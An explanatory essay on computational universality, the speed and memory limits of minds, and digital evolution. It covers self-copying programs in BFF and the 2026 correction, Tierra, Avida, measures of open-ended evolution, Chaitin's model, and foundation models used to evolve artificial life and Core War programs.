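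This principle combines two claims. The first, which most computer scientists would accept, is that nothing in nature computes more than a universal machine can. The second, bolder claim is that nearly everything that looks complicated reaches that level, even from a simple starting point. The proof about Rule 110 supports the second claim by showing that an extremely simple rule can be universal, but it covers only that rule and only carefully prepared starting rows. Wolfram is confident in the principle but accepts that parts of it could be wrong. Cotler and colleagues think it plausible that only a small or vanishing share of all possible automata, counted in certain ways, are locally universal. If complicated-looking rules are common among all possible automata, such a small share would go against the intuition behind Wolfram's view.

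Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations sets people apart from everything else known, whereas under Wolfram's principle a brain computes at the same level as a turbulent stream. Yet if either is right, an artificial successor could be faster than a human mind or have more memory, but it could not be different in kind.

### Time, memory and learning

The definition of universality ignores how long a computation takes and how much memory it uses, but people and computers have limited time and memory. Several commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* therefore argue that a large enough difference in speed or memory amounts to a difference in kind. A mind that can't hold a theory in its memory can't understand it, even if a larger mind of the same design could.

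One of them also questions the argument about pencil and paper. A person who follows written instructions for years and correctly works out, symbol by symbol, what a far larger mind would think may understand none of it. Any understanding belongs to the person and the paper together. Crediting it to the person alone is close to the problem of the cheating decoder, where someone credits one part of a system with work that another part has done. The same commenter accepts that if engineers gradually joined new hardware to a brain, so that its owner came to think with it, the enlarged person could understand anything. That concedes much of Deutsch's position, but the enlarged person's brain would differ from the brains people have now.

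Deutsch accepts that time sets limits, and told Patel that people could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem in the age of the universe. The problem is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. A computer that checks a billion routes a second needs about two years to try them all, and one that is a million times faster needs about a minute. With 30 cities, the faster computer needs about 140 million years. However, programs that rule out most routes without checking them have found the shortest trip through tens of thousands of cities. All these computers are universal, and in practice they differ mostly in the quality of their programs.

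Wolfram doesn't think his principle settles what larger minds could do. His 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* distinguishes what brains do from "computation in general". A brain has a fixed number of neurons, and an adult can keep only about five to seven items in working memory, which is one reason people can't run computer code in their heads. Brains cope by finding regularities that let them skip most of the detail. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words for such regularities, while artificial neural networks can easily contain millions of concepts, most of which have no name. A larger brain might work with far more concepts and more deeply nested thoughts. Wolfram suggests that people listening to such a mind might be like a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

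He also describes a limit that would apply to any mind. Many systems have no general shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to go through all the steps. A larger brain could find more of the exceptions, but it could not predict everything.

Universality also doesn't distinguish systems that learn from those that don't. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, separates intelligence into three nested levels. A system at the lowest level chooses the best action given its goals, its memories and what it senses. The second level adds learning throughout the system's life, and the highest adds many other human capacities, such as language, self-awareness and collaboration. Two universal computers can be at different levels because the levels depend on what a system actually does. For example, a program that never updates its memory stays at the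 lowest level, however fast it runs.

Speed alone can still make an enormous difference. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds and about 2,700 years' worth in a day. Even if a person could have every thought it had, people might find it as hard to predict or keep up with as a mind of a different kind.

The rest of the world would still run at its normal speed. A one-second wait for a person's answer would be equivalent to more than eleven days of the mind's own thinking, and a one-day experiment would be equivalent to 2,700 years. If a tenth of a research project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster. The full million-fold advantage applies only to work that a mind can do by thinking alone, such as mathematics.

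Deutsch answers worries about speed by arguing that the technology that makes machines think faster will also make people think faster. That may be true in the long run, but whether it resolves the worry depends on timing. Moving a program to a faster computer can take minutes, whereas nobody knows how to speed up a living brain a million times. Patel also doubts that people could easily increase the speed and memory of their brains. If machines had a million-fold speed advantage for even a few years, they would have time for millions of years of thought, and people might catch up too late for it to matter.

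The same essay by Deutsch gives a reason to doubt that universal minds must improve quickly. He argues that our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years, but made progress so slowly that in a typical generation nobody benefited from it. He blames cultures that punished new ideas and trained children to imitate their elders exactly. This explanation is speculative, since there is little direct evidence of how prehistoric people raised their children, but the archaeological record does show very long periods in which stone tools hardly changed. If the people who made those tools were universal explainers, as Deutsch believes, then thousands of generations of them lived without starting anything like an intelligence explosion.

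## How self-copying programs arise from random code

Von Neumann and Langton designed their self-copying machines, but the first replicators on Earth arose without a designer. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether the same could happen in a computer. The team, mostly at Google, filled a computer's memory with random bytes and ran them as programs. In many runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over. Two years later, members of the team found that they had partly misidentified what caused this.

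### Random tapes, joined and run

The team's system, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands that a Swiss student named Urban Müller devised in 1993. Ordinary Brainfuck stores a program separately from its data, but BFF puts both on one tape, so a program can overwrite itself and whatever lies next to it.

A run starts with a "soup" of 2¹⁷ (131,072) tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, and ten of them are instructions. Four of these move two heads left or right along the tape. Two add 1 to or subtract 1 from the byte under the first head, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two are brackets that make a loop. The computer skips the other 246 values, so a random tape has only two or three instructions on average. In each epoch, the computer does the following:

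1. It picks tapes at random, two at a time, and joins each pair end to end.
2. It runs the joined tape from the left until the program ends or the computer has read 8,192 characters.
3. It cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup, changed or not.

The computer also randomises a few bytes, at a default rate of 0.024%. It never adds or removes a tape, so a pattern lasts until something writes over it. There is no fitness function to score the tapes or reward any behaviour.

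One replicator from these runs has a loop at its core. Both heads start at the first byte of the joined tape.

1. The write head moves one place left, which takes it round to the far end of the neighbour's tape.
2. The computer copies the byte under the read head to the write head's position.
3. The read head moves one place right.
4. If the byte there is not zero, the loop starts again.

After 64 rounds, the neighbour's tape is a mirror image of the replicator, whatever that tape held before. The reversed copy would normally be useless, but it works here because the replicator is a palindrome, with the same instructions in reverse order at its other end. The replicator must be on the left, because otherwise the other tape's code runs first and may destroy it.

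### High-order entropy

The team needed a way to detect a takeover without taking every program apart. It defined a measure called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = *H* − *K*/*n*

Here *H* is the Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the soup's bytes are spread over the possible values. *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the whole soup, and *n* is the number of bytes. Nobody can compute *K* in general, so the team used the soup's compressed size instead.

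In random noise, *H* is 8 bits per byte and compression saves nothing, so the difference is about zero. A soup of only zeros also scores zero, because both terms are zero. If one tape with 64 different bytes fills the whole soup, *H* is 6 bits, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6. A high score therefore indicates that the soup contains many copies of a varied sequence of bytes. The team counted a score of 1 as a transition.

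Of 1,000 runs, 40% made the transition within 16,000 epochs. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, about 50% did. Of 1,000 runs stopped after 128 epochs, long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread, only three had made the transition. When the team planted one handwritten replicator in each soup, 22% of runs made the transition in the same time. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another, and seldom because of mutation or a replicator in the initial code. These figures cover only takeovers, so they exclude any replicator that appeared and soon died out.

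### Where replicators appeared and where they did not

Replicators arose more easily in a variant of Forth, a language whose instructions work on a stack of numbers, because a single byte can copy itself onto the neighbouring tape. Almost every run made the transition within 1,000 epochs, and programs that copy whole tapes developed from the one-byte copier. A different Forth variant produced replicators on one long tape of 65,536 bytes with no separate programs, usually after about 180 billion instructions. The team found no Forth instruction set that worked unaltered in both settings.

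The team also tried the instruction sets of two real microprocessors. On a grid of 16-byte programs for the Zilog Z80, a chip from 1976, the first replicators wrote to their neighbours by pushing bytes onto the stack. Sturdier replicators that used the chip's block-copy instructions later displaced them. The Intel 8080 produced replicators made of the same two bytes repeated.

No self-replicating programs arose in SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. The soup stayed almost completely random through billions of executions. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, since a handwritten one often took over the soup quickly. The shortest one the team could write took 60 bytes. A modified version of the language needed only 25, but still no replicators arose. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string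 would match about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. The team suspects that the length of the shortest replicator strongly affects whether replicators arise, but expects other factors to matter too.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the founder of the Google team, wrote in Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, that life seems to need little more than an environment that supports computation, some randomness and enough time. SUBLEQ meets the first condition because it can carry out any computation, but "enough time" in its case might be longer than the age of the universe.

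A replicator that fills its whole tape has no room for anything else. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, using 32-byte Z80 programs that could also solve polynomials. In the basic version, programs that gave the right answers were always picked for an interaction, while the others had a 30% chance. The earliest successful replicators were long chains of instructions that used all 32 bytes, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Replicators built on the block-copy instruction needed only a few bytes, and many of their descendants filled the free space with arithmetic. These compact replicators also took over when there were no tasks, because they survive mutation better, but tasks sped up the takeover. The free space corresponds to D in von Neumann's design, the part that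 can vary freely. The programs evolved copying themselves, but the experimenters supplied the tasks and the reward.

### The 2026 correction

By 2026 the team had a detector that could recognise a single replicator. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, used it to separate the discovery of a replicator from its spread.

The detector joins a candidate program to random bytes, runs the pair, joins the offspring to fresh random bytes, and continues for five generations. It repeats this in separate lineages and compares the results byte by byte. The candidate counts as a replicator if it scores at least 48 out of 64. The threshold is below 64 because a working replicator can leave some unimportant bytes uncopied.

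With the detector, the team could compare BFF with a much simpler method, which is to make up random programs and test each one.

| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF interactions | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
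| A coin flip for each byte between instructions and all other values | 450,000 |
| The same coin flip, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The BFF figure corresponds to 2.5 million interactions, each of which can change two programs. Adding the number 64 helps because it makes it easier for a program to start with its heads exactly one tape length apart. With that distribution, random sampling needed about a fiftieth as many programs as BFF. (The paper gives a factor of 25, which fits a comparison with BFF's interactions instead of its programs.)

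Sampling replaces every byte each time, while a BFF interaction changes only one or two in a hundred, so the team also tried random mutation at rates similar to BFF's. With all values equally likely, mutation needed 200 to 440 million programs, far more than BFF. With the coin flip it needed 2 to 4 million, slightly fewer than BFF, and with the number 64 added it needed 1 million or fewer.

So BFF beats a completely blind search. It starts with uniformly random bytes and shifts the mix towards instructions without help, whereas a person who knew the language chose the coin flip. But even this crude choice was enough to remove BFF's advantage. Interaction is not an unusually good way to find replicators, though it does spread them through the soup, which random sampling can't do.

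The correction also undermines Agüera y Arcas's explanation that BFF works by symbiogenesis, in which simpler replicators merge into a more complex one. Biologists use the word for events such as the origin of mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. On his account, short pieces of code in BFF that copy themselves badly would meet, copy better together, and continue as a unit.

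In *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation* (2026), a talk published by Machine Learning Street Talk, he described an experiment he regarded as proof. The computer traced the ancestry of each new replicator as a tree of mergers and cancelled any interaction that made the tree too deep. With a limit of 24 levels, it cancelled only about one interaction in a thousand, yet no takeover happened.

Knierim and colleagues ran similar tests with the new detector. They defined a merger as copying at least two neighbouring bytes that no earlier step had copied together. They limited either the depth of the tree or its width, the number of different parents a string has. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat later even with a limit of 2, but they did not take over. When the team forbade all copying, so that programs could only add or subtract 1, a replicator still appeared within 50 million epochs in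 40% of runs.

The definition of a merger may explain why a limit on mergers could stop replicators from spreading without preventing their discovery. When a replicator first copies itself in full, it usually copies together bytes that no earlier step had copied together. This counts as a merger, so the limit can cancel the copy.

In a 2026 interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, Agüera y Arcas accepted that the complexity in BFF is no greater than random selection can produce. But he stressed that replicators arise even with the mutation rate at zero, a finding that had surprised him and that the correction does not change. Knierim and colleagues still believe that living things benefit greatly from recombining their genes, but they no longer consider BFF a good model of how this works.

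### Earlier digital replicators

The idea that mergers start evolution is much older than BFF. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli tested it on an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann worked. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues have rebuilt his system and describe his experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026).

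Barricelli used a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number. In the next generation, a 3 copies itself three cells to the right and a −3 copies itself three cells to the left. If the number lands where another number stood, it makes a further copy, shifted by that other number's value, so numbers can lead to more copies of one another. When two different numbers land on the same cell, a collision rule either clears the cell or puts a new number there, such as their sum, and this serves as mutation.

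Some numbers formed groups that spread as a unit. Barricelli called these groups symbioorganisms, and reported that some lived as parasites, repaired damage or exchanged parts in a way that resembled sexual reproduction. He lacked the computing power to check these claims rigorously. His larger runs ended in what he called "organized homogeneity", with one simple pattern repeated across the whole row. Using different collision rules in different regions kept the row changing for longer.

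Barricelli's numbers copy themselves because the rule makes them do so, like the lit cells in the trivial case that Langton wanted to exclude. Barricelli's experiments produced cooperation between numbers that could already copy themselves. In BFF, by contrast, a program has to do the copying itself.

In 1996, A. N. Pargellis built a system closer to BFF, in which replicators arose from random instructions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues distinguished their work from his because his replicators came from lucky starting code or from mutations of poor copiers. That contrast has mattered less since the correction, because replicators can also arise through luck or mutation in BFF.

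Researchers can also measure how rare replicators are by testing every possible program of a given length. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) did this in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, using Avida, a digital world where short programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. Avida has 26 instructions, so there are about 209 billion programs of length eight. Of these, 914 can reproduce, or one in 228 million, and no program of length seven can.

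Almost 96% of the 914 self-copying programs belong to 13 clusters, in which changing one instruction turns one self-copying program into another. The programs also fall into two families with different copying methods, and in the follow-up experiments only one family evolved the ability to do logical calculations. Which program happens to arise first can therefore limit what evolution achieves later. All 914 programs contain three ready-made instructions: one that sets aside memory for the offspring, one that copies, and one that splits the offspring off. Self-copying programs would be far less likely to arise by chance if they had to build these operations from simpler ones.

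### The comparison with gelation

In his talk, Agüera y Arcas described the takeover in BFF as gelation, the process by which a jelly sets. In the mathematical model of gelation, a quantity becomes infinite at a definite time. This is called a finite-time singularity, so the comparison can look like support for a technological singularity.

As a jelly cools, its molecules join into clusters, which join into larger clusters. The physicist Marian Smoluchowski described such processes in the early twentieth century. If *nₖ* is the number of clusters made of *k* units, then

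d*nₖ*/d*t* = ½ Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) *nᵢnⱼ* − *nₖ* Σ *K*(*k*, *j*) *nⱼ*

The first sum covers all pairs of sizes that add up to *k* and gives the rate at which clusters of size *k* form. The second gives the rate at which they disappear by joining other clusters. *K*(*i*, *j*) is how readily clusters of sizes *i* and *j* join.

How clusters grow depends on *K*. The units all start out separate, and *S* is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen unit at time *t*. If size makes no difference and *K* = 1, then *S* = 1 + *t*, which is steady growth. If *K* = *i* + *j*, growth is exponential. If *K* = *i* × *j*, then *S* = 1/(1 − *t*), so the average is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and infinite at 1. This is the case in which clusters "diverge to infinite size", in Agüera y Arcas's words. In a real bowl, which holds a limited amount of jelly, a single network stretches from side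 to side.

The match with BFF is loose. A set jelly is one connected object, whereas a soup after a takeover is thousands of separate tapes, none longer than 64 bytes. Ordinary doubling is enough to explain the jump in the number of copies, since 17 doublings turn one tape into 131,072. Agüera y Arcas applies the equations to the pieces of code that merge before the takeover, but the merged string can be shorter than the strings that formed it. He told the Poggio Lab that part of this theory was unpublished and that there were "still some issues" in applying it to BFF. The correction also removes his main experimental evidence that replicators have to form by merging.

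Even a perfect match would not be evidence of intelligence. In the equation, the number of units stuck together becomes infinite, but no term describes what a cluster can do. The molecules in jelly, for example, link into one enormous molecule without becoming intelligent. Connecting size to intelligence requires the further assumption that larger merged things are more capable. Agüera y Arcas believes this of brains, societies and AI models, but the evidence has to come from those cases, because BFF's replicators do not become more intelligent as they spread.

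### What the interpreter supplies

BFF's replicators depend on an interpreter outside the soup, which reads and executes each byte. The interpreter copies a byte in one step without error, places the heads at the start, and stops any loop that runs too long. Nothing on a tape can damage it. Like a quine, a replicator in BFF copies only its own code, not the interpreter that runs it.

A cell's genes encode the machinery that reads them. Ashford and colleagues point out that in living things this interpreter evolves along with the code, while in BFF it stays fixed. A mutation can change how a cell reads its genes as well as what they contain, but no mutation in BFF can change what an instruction means.

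Agüera y Arcas thinks the step from chemistry to life is not very large. Chemical reactions change their surroundings and can depend on conditions, which he considers the minimum for a programming language. He also cites a recently discovered short RNA sequence that can replicate itself. RNA is a promising candidate for the first replicator because one molecule can both store a sequence and speed up reactions, so it could have been both the code and the machinery that reads it. Chemists still don't know how life began, and the review *What it takes to solve the origins of life* (Asche, Bautista et al., 2026) calls the question "a major scientific challenge".

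An RNA replicator also needs a supply of building blocks, energy to join them, and surroundings where it lasts long enough to finish a copy. In BFF, the neighbouring tape serves as raw material, bytes do not decay, and the model does not include energy.

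## Whether digital evolution keeps producing greater complexity

Self-copying programs evolve new abilities, some of them complicated, but in most digital worlds they eventually stop producing new ones. An early burst of new abilities is not enough to support the claim that replicators evolve complexity, because that claim is based on life on Earth, which has produced new forms for about four billion years. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to build a digital world that does the same on a smaller scale.

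### Tierra

Tom Ray started Tierra with a working replicator because he wanted to imitate the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared suddenly, rather than the origin of life. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray argued that most simulations of evolution were dead ends because the programmer decided in advance which genes could exist and what counted as fitness. Tierra has no fitness function that scores its programs.

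Ray also had to deal with brittleness, the tendency of machine code to break at almost any random change, which had kept computer viruses from evolving. He borrowed two remedies from molecular biology. First, Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, close to the size of the genetic code, and none of them contains a number. By comparison, Ray counted about 10¹¹ possible instructions in Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer, when he included the numbers attached to them. Second, Tierra's jump instructions carry a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead of an address. The computer looks for the nearest complementary pattern, so a jump marked 0001 leads to 1110. Molecules in a cell find each other similarly, by matching shapes.

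The hand-written ancestor has 80 instructions and, like Laing's automata, no separate description of itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length, allocates a block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and starts the copy running. Ray placed one ancestor in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. About 375 copies filled it to 80%, and from then on a routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs first, but removed programs sooner if they made many errors. Random bit flips, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, supplied most of the variation.

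Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One arises from a single flipped bit, which turns the pattern at the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the pattern that marks a program's end. The mutant measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying routine. They can still reproduce by using a neighbour's, because Tierra lets programs run one another's code but not overwrite it.

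Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved some resistance to parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around it. Hyper-parasites also evolved. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it never regains control, and its processor keeps copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. Later programs could reproduce only beside close relatives, and cheats evolved that exploited them. Ray wrote only the ancestor, and all the other programs evolved from it.

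The smallest program needed just 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Sayama's evoloops shrank too, because smaller loops reproduced faster. Ray could counteract this trend in his own system with a setting that gives longer programs more processor time, so the experimenter influences the direction of evolution even without a fitness function.

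Ray described the result as open-ended evolution, but Standish (2002), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, writes that both Tierra and Avida "ultimately peter out". To measure whether Tierra's programs become more complex, he estimated how much of each program matters. A position in a program contributes a full instruction's worth of information if only one of the 32 instructions will work there, and nothing if any of them would work equally well. He judged whether two programs behaved differently by running programs against one another in pairs and comparing the outcomes.

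Standish allocated processor time in proportion to program length, so that longer programs were not penalized. Over 6 billion executed instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity showed no sign of rising. The ancestor had a complexity score of about 70, while a later program of 397 instructions scored about 34, so most of its length was padding. He warned that the run was not especially long, and that useful code might take much longer to build up in the padding.

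The usual explanation is that the programs quickly use up the opportunities in a simple environment. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (Maley, 1999) adds that most of Tierra's innovations replaced what came before. The first parasites opened up a new way of living alongside their hosts, but later winners tended to drive earlier species extinct, so variety did not keep growing. Ray later developed a version that ran across the Internet, hoping that conditions there would provide the richness Tierra lacked. Standish reports that by 2002 Ray's team had multicellular programs that stayed multicellular despite mutation, but not the growth in complexity they wanted.

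### Stepping stones in Avida

In Avida, experimenters can set tasks and give processor time as a reward for completing them. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to test Darwin's view that organs such as the eye must have evolved through many intermediate stages.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic functions. Of its 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and 35 were blanks. The team watched for EQU, short for "equals", a function that compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's only logical instruction is NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs, more than any of the eight simpler functions in the experiment, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions.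 The first time a program performed a function, it sped up by a factor of 2 for the easiest functions and 32 for EQU. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million different ones on average, against 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which EQU could have developed. The middle row of the table covers all 36 ways of leaving out the rewards for one or two simpler functions, with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once in every case,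 so no particular simpler function was essential.

Because the computer recorded every birth, the team could trace each success back to the ancestor. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step, through a change to one instruction. Disabling any one of 35 of the program's 60 instructions destroyed the new function, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had removed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Yet when the team reversed that mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed those paths.

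Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, because complex features evolve from simpler ones that are already useful. The reply is a sound defence of Darwin, but it gives less support to the claim that replicators evolve complexity when left to themselves, because people chose the nine functions and doubled the reward for each extra NAND a function required. The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions receives about 33 million times the processor time of an equally long program that performs none, but it earns nothing for any further function.

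In nature, other organisms set many of the tasks. When a host evolves resistance to its parasites, they face a new problem, and if they solve it, the host faces another. A later Avida study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, reported that this kind of coevolution led to complex traits and increased the capacity to evolve further.

Experimenters usually set the mutation rate as well. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, trained neural networks to copy their own 100-bit genomes, so mutations came from the networks' copying errors. A population of 1,000 networks adapted over 6,000 generations, and its mutation rate evolved. The researchers still decided that a network's number of offspring would depend on how well it recognised handwritten digits.

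### What counts as open-ended

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of adaptation without settling down. Researchers do not agree on a more exact definition, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) describes it as novelty, functional complexity and adaptation arising together, and calls it an open question how closely the three are related. In Standish's run of Tierra, new forms kept appearing while complexity stayed flat, so novelty can continue without greater complexity.

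Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed the best-known measures, the evolutionary activity statistics. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, applied them to whole genotypes in a computer model and to families of species in the fossil record. Each type *i* has a counter, *aᵢ*, which goes up by one for every time step the type survives. Three quantities follow from the counters:

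- Diversity, *D*, is the number of types alive.
- Mean activity is the sum of all the counters divided by *D*.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that have just reached a threshold age, divided by *D*.

If three types are alive, aged 2, 5 and 11, then *D* is 3 and the mean activity is 18/3 = 6. With a threshold of 5, only the second type counts as new, and the new activity is 5/3.

The threshold is meant to exclude types that survived by luck. The researchers set it by running a "neutral shadow" of the model, in which births and deaths happen at the same moments but parents and victims are picked at random. Types that last longer than is normal in the shadow probably survived because they were well adapted. A system has unbounded evolutionary activity if its diversity keeps growing and new adaptive types keep arriving. The fossil record passed this test, but Echo, a model by John Holland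 in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not.

Maley then built a toy model that passed the statistical test. Each square of a grid holds a host with a fixed 32-bit pattern. Parasites spread across the grid, mutate, and displace their neighbours if they match the local host at least as well. Diversity rises because the parasites are still filling the grid, and new activity rises because better matches keep replacing worse ones. New activity was still below the neutral shadow's when the run ended, so Maley had to extrapolate that trend. The parasites can only ever match bits. Maley called the success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure.

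The statistics can rise without anything interesting happening because they count how many new types last, not what those types do. A parasite that matches one more bit counts as much as the first animal with eyes. Empty space alone can also produce growth. Maley stopped his model when the grid was half full because any finite world eventually reaches a ceiling, even Earth, with its limited number of molecules.

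By a less formal standard, digital worlds clearly fall short of nature. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that the open-endedness of biology was still out of reach, and that nobody understood its causes well enough to engineer it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) says that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

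### Chaitin's evolving software

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin looked for an evolving system that provably never stops improving. In the model in his 2012 book *Proving Darwin*, the organism is a program that prints one whole number and stops, and its fitness is that number. The *N*th busy-beaver number is the largest number that any program of up to *N* bits can print, so fitness can't keep rising unless the organism gains information. The busy-beaver numbers grow faster than any computable formula.

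Only one organism exists at a time. At each step, coin tosses produce a mutation, which is a program that takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. A particular mutation of *K* bits therefore has a probability of 2⁻ᴷ. The new organism replaces the old one if it prints a larger number.

Chaitin compared three ways to reach the *N*th busy-beaver number:

- Exhaustive search, which starts afresh at every try, takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps.
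- Cumulative random mutation takes between *N*² and *N*³ steps.
- Design, in which someone picks the best mutation each time, takes about *N* steps.

For *N* = 100, ignoring constant factors, exhaustive search takes about 10³⁰ steps, evolution takes between ten thousand and a million, and design takes a hundred.

The result for evolution depends on a number called Ω, the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses eventually stops. Anyone who knew the first *N* bits of Ω could run all programs side by side until enough of them had stopped to account for those bits. Any program of up to *N* bits still running then would never stop, so the largest number printed by those that had stopped would be the *N*th busy-beaver number. An organism can therefore consist mainly of an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low, and better estimates let it print larger numbers.

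Mutation number *K* adds 2⁻ᴷ to the estimate. If the total is still below Ω, the organism improves, and if it is above, the organism runs forever and has to be thrown out. Writing down *K* takes little more than log₂ *K* bits, so this mutation turns up about once in every *K* tries, or slightly less often. Getting the first *N* mutations in order takes somewhat more than *N* × *N* tries.

Random evolution comes surprisingly close to design in this model, but only if organisms that never stop are removed. No program can identify them all, so Chaitin gives the model an oracle that determines whether each organism will stop. A time limit could replace the oracle, but it would also remove slow organisms that would have printed enormous numbers. The model has no population, self-copying or surroundings, and a single mutation can rewrite the whole organism. Its lesson for digital worlds is mostly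 about using a task with no end point. An organism can always print a larger number, whereas Avida's list of rewards ends after nine functions.

Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Hector Zenil and colleagues asked what properties any open-ended system must have. Gershenson (2024), in *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, summarises their result as showing that undecidability and irreducibility are conditions for open-endedness. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it in every case, and a process is irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run it. Roughly, if a program could always recognise when a system had reached a well-adapted state, a short program could find the thousandth such state by running the system and counting. That state would have a very short description, so the complexity of well-adapted states could not keep growing in a stable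 way. In related work with Narsis Kiani, Hernández-Orozco and Zenil found that mutations biased towards simple patterns can speed up evolution on small problems, compared with uniformly random mutations.

Undecidability may be necessary for complexity to keep growing, but it is easy to achieve. Ray expected that evolving machine code could reach any level of complexity, because instruction sets like Tierra's are computationally universal. With unlimited memory, such a system also has undecidable behaviour, yet Tierra still stopped producing novelty.

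### Foundation models as breeders

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. Researchers now use these models to look for promising digital worlds and to write the mutations inside them.

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes ASAL, a system that can search for a simulated world that matches a description. It uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for things that people find similar. When the team asked for "one cell" followed by "two cells", ASAL found a rule under which a cell copies itself. ASAL can also search for lasting novelty. A world scores well if its picture at each moment is very different from even the most similar earlier picture.

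The team scored every two-dimensional cellular automaton of the same kind as the Game of Life. Each cell in these automata is either on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. A rule therefore consists of 18 yes-or-no choices, which gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, and the best rules produced patterns that neither froze nor exploded.

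The score picks out a rule people already found interesting, which is encouraging. But it measures what looks new to an image model during a run of limited length, and a picture can keep changing without containing anything that adapts. The team did not search for open-endedness in Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life with gliding creatures, or in Boids, a flocking simulation, because early tests suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) used foundation models to drive the search in Lenia towards continually new behaviour, so much of the push for novelty comes from those models rather than from competition among Lenia's creatures.

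Core War offers a more direct test, because its programs compete. These programs, called warriors, share a memory of typically 8,000 cells, and each tries to crash the others, for example by planting instructions that kill any process that runs them. Ray doubted in 1991 that such programs would ever evolve, because their code was too brittle. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the mutations.

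The team first evolved one warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied with 96% of the human-written ones, but each had become a specialist and on average defeated or tied with only 28%. The team then set up an arms race in which the language model evolved a new warrior each round to beat the winners of earlier rounds, which stayed in the contest unchanged. Over 96 such races, the warriors became better against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one of the best defeated or tied with about 85% of them.

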